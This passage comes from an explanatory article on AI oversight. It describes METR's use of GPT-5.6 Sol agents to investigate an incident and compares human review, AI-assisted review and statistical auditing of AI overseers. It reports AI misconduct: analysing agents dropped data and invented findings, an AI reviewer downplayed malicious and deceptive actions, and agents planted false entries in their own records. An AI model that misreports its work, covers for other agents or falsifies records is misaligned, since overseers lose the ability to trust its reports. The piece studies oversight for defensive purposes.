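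They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents looked for patterns, picked out a small number of extracts for people to inspect, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The people read selected extracts, questioned OpenAI's researchers and checked parts of the AI's work.

Checking was difficult because extracts often made no sense without a lot of context, and the AI's own reports were long, hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. METR says its team had to defer to the AI to a substantial extent. The team found that one AI agent had left a lot of data out of a draft chart and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of these mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect that other mistakes remain.

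The AI also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its account failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent, running the same model, to review the action, it moved further from the human reading and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception either. Some agents had also placed false entries in their own records. The team estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, although all those it found were small and easy to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

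METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. If both are true, overseers with limited time must choose between a careful account of a tiny part of the evidence and a less reliable account of nearly all of it.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample like this can show how much material is missing, but understanding the agents' behaviour required context that no single message contained.

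### What people would still do

Nobody has a realistic plan for people to read everything that capable systems produce. Opinions differ on which parts of the work people must keep.

#### Understanding every answer that matters

One view is that people should rely on an AI's answer only if a person understands why it is right. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents this as a hope for debate between AIs with a human moderator. The models would help a person reach the answer, but trust in it would depend on the person's own understanding.

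This view is most convincing for questions of value. Whether a medical chatbot should put a patient's privacy above a relative's worry depends on what people want, and a more capable model cannot settle it by having more information. Using models to assess each other also raises a problem of trust, because a model can be connected to the system under review in a way that a person is not. The investigators faced this problem when they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to study an incident that involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

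People may also make different mistakes from an AI. If an AI overseer misses 10% of failures, a person who catches half of those would cut the misses to 5%, even if that person were much worse than the AI overall. But this helps only if the person does catch failures that the AI misses. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI classifier had let through.

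The main difficulty with requiring human understanding is that it limits AI to the pace at which people can follow it. An organisation could accept this limit for a few decisions, such as whether to release a model, but not for every step an agent takes. Competitors who skipped the requirement would also move faster.

#### Leaving most of the reading to AI

If trained assistants read everything and bring the important parts to people, oversight can cover far more material. Assistants already find certain faults better than many reviewers do, as OpenAI's code critic did with inserted bugs. AI help also let METR's team understand the July incident much faster than it could have alone.

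Many programmers already use AI when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the type of use, let it write review comments with no person involved.

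The survey also found that 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. These checks protect them from false alarms, but not from faults that the assistant leaves out or makes sound harmless.

Using an assistant from a different developer would reduce the risk that it shares the overseen model's blind spots, though models trained on similar data may still share some. Reading a random sample of the raw material would leave overseers less time for the cases the assistant ranks as most serious, but without it they would have no independent measure of how much the assistant misses.

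#### Auditing the AI overseers

People could step back further by letting AI overseers give the verdicts and checking only how well those overseers perform. This is the only arrangement in which the human work need not grow with the output, because the size of an audit depends on how precise the answer needs to be, not on how much the AI has reviewed. If a person rechecks 400 randomly chosen verdicts and finds 20 mistakes, the AI's error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%, whether it gave ten thousand verdicts or ten million.

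Audits are much weaker against rare, serious failures. If an AI overseer approves ten million actions and people recheck 3,000 of them without finding a problem, up to about 10,000 of the approved actions could still be bad, by the rule of three. Planted failures help only with the kinds of failure people know how to plant.

An auditor must also be able to establish the right answer. If the AI's verdict rests on an argument whose flaw nobody can find, an audit measures only whether the conclusion sounds plausible. And people who only audit may lose the everyday practice that lets them recognise a bad verdict.

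An organisation can use different arrangements for different decisions. It could hand over routine code changes once planted faults and slow rechecks showed that the AI reviewer missed few serious problems, and still require a person to understand any change to the reviewer itself. When the coding model was updated, people would have to take the work back, or at least repeat the tests, because the new version could make different mistakes.
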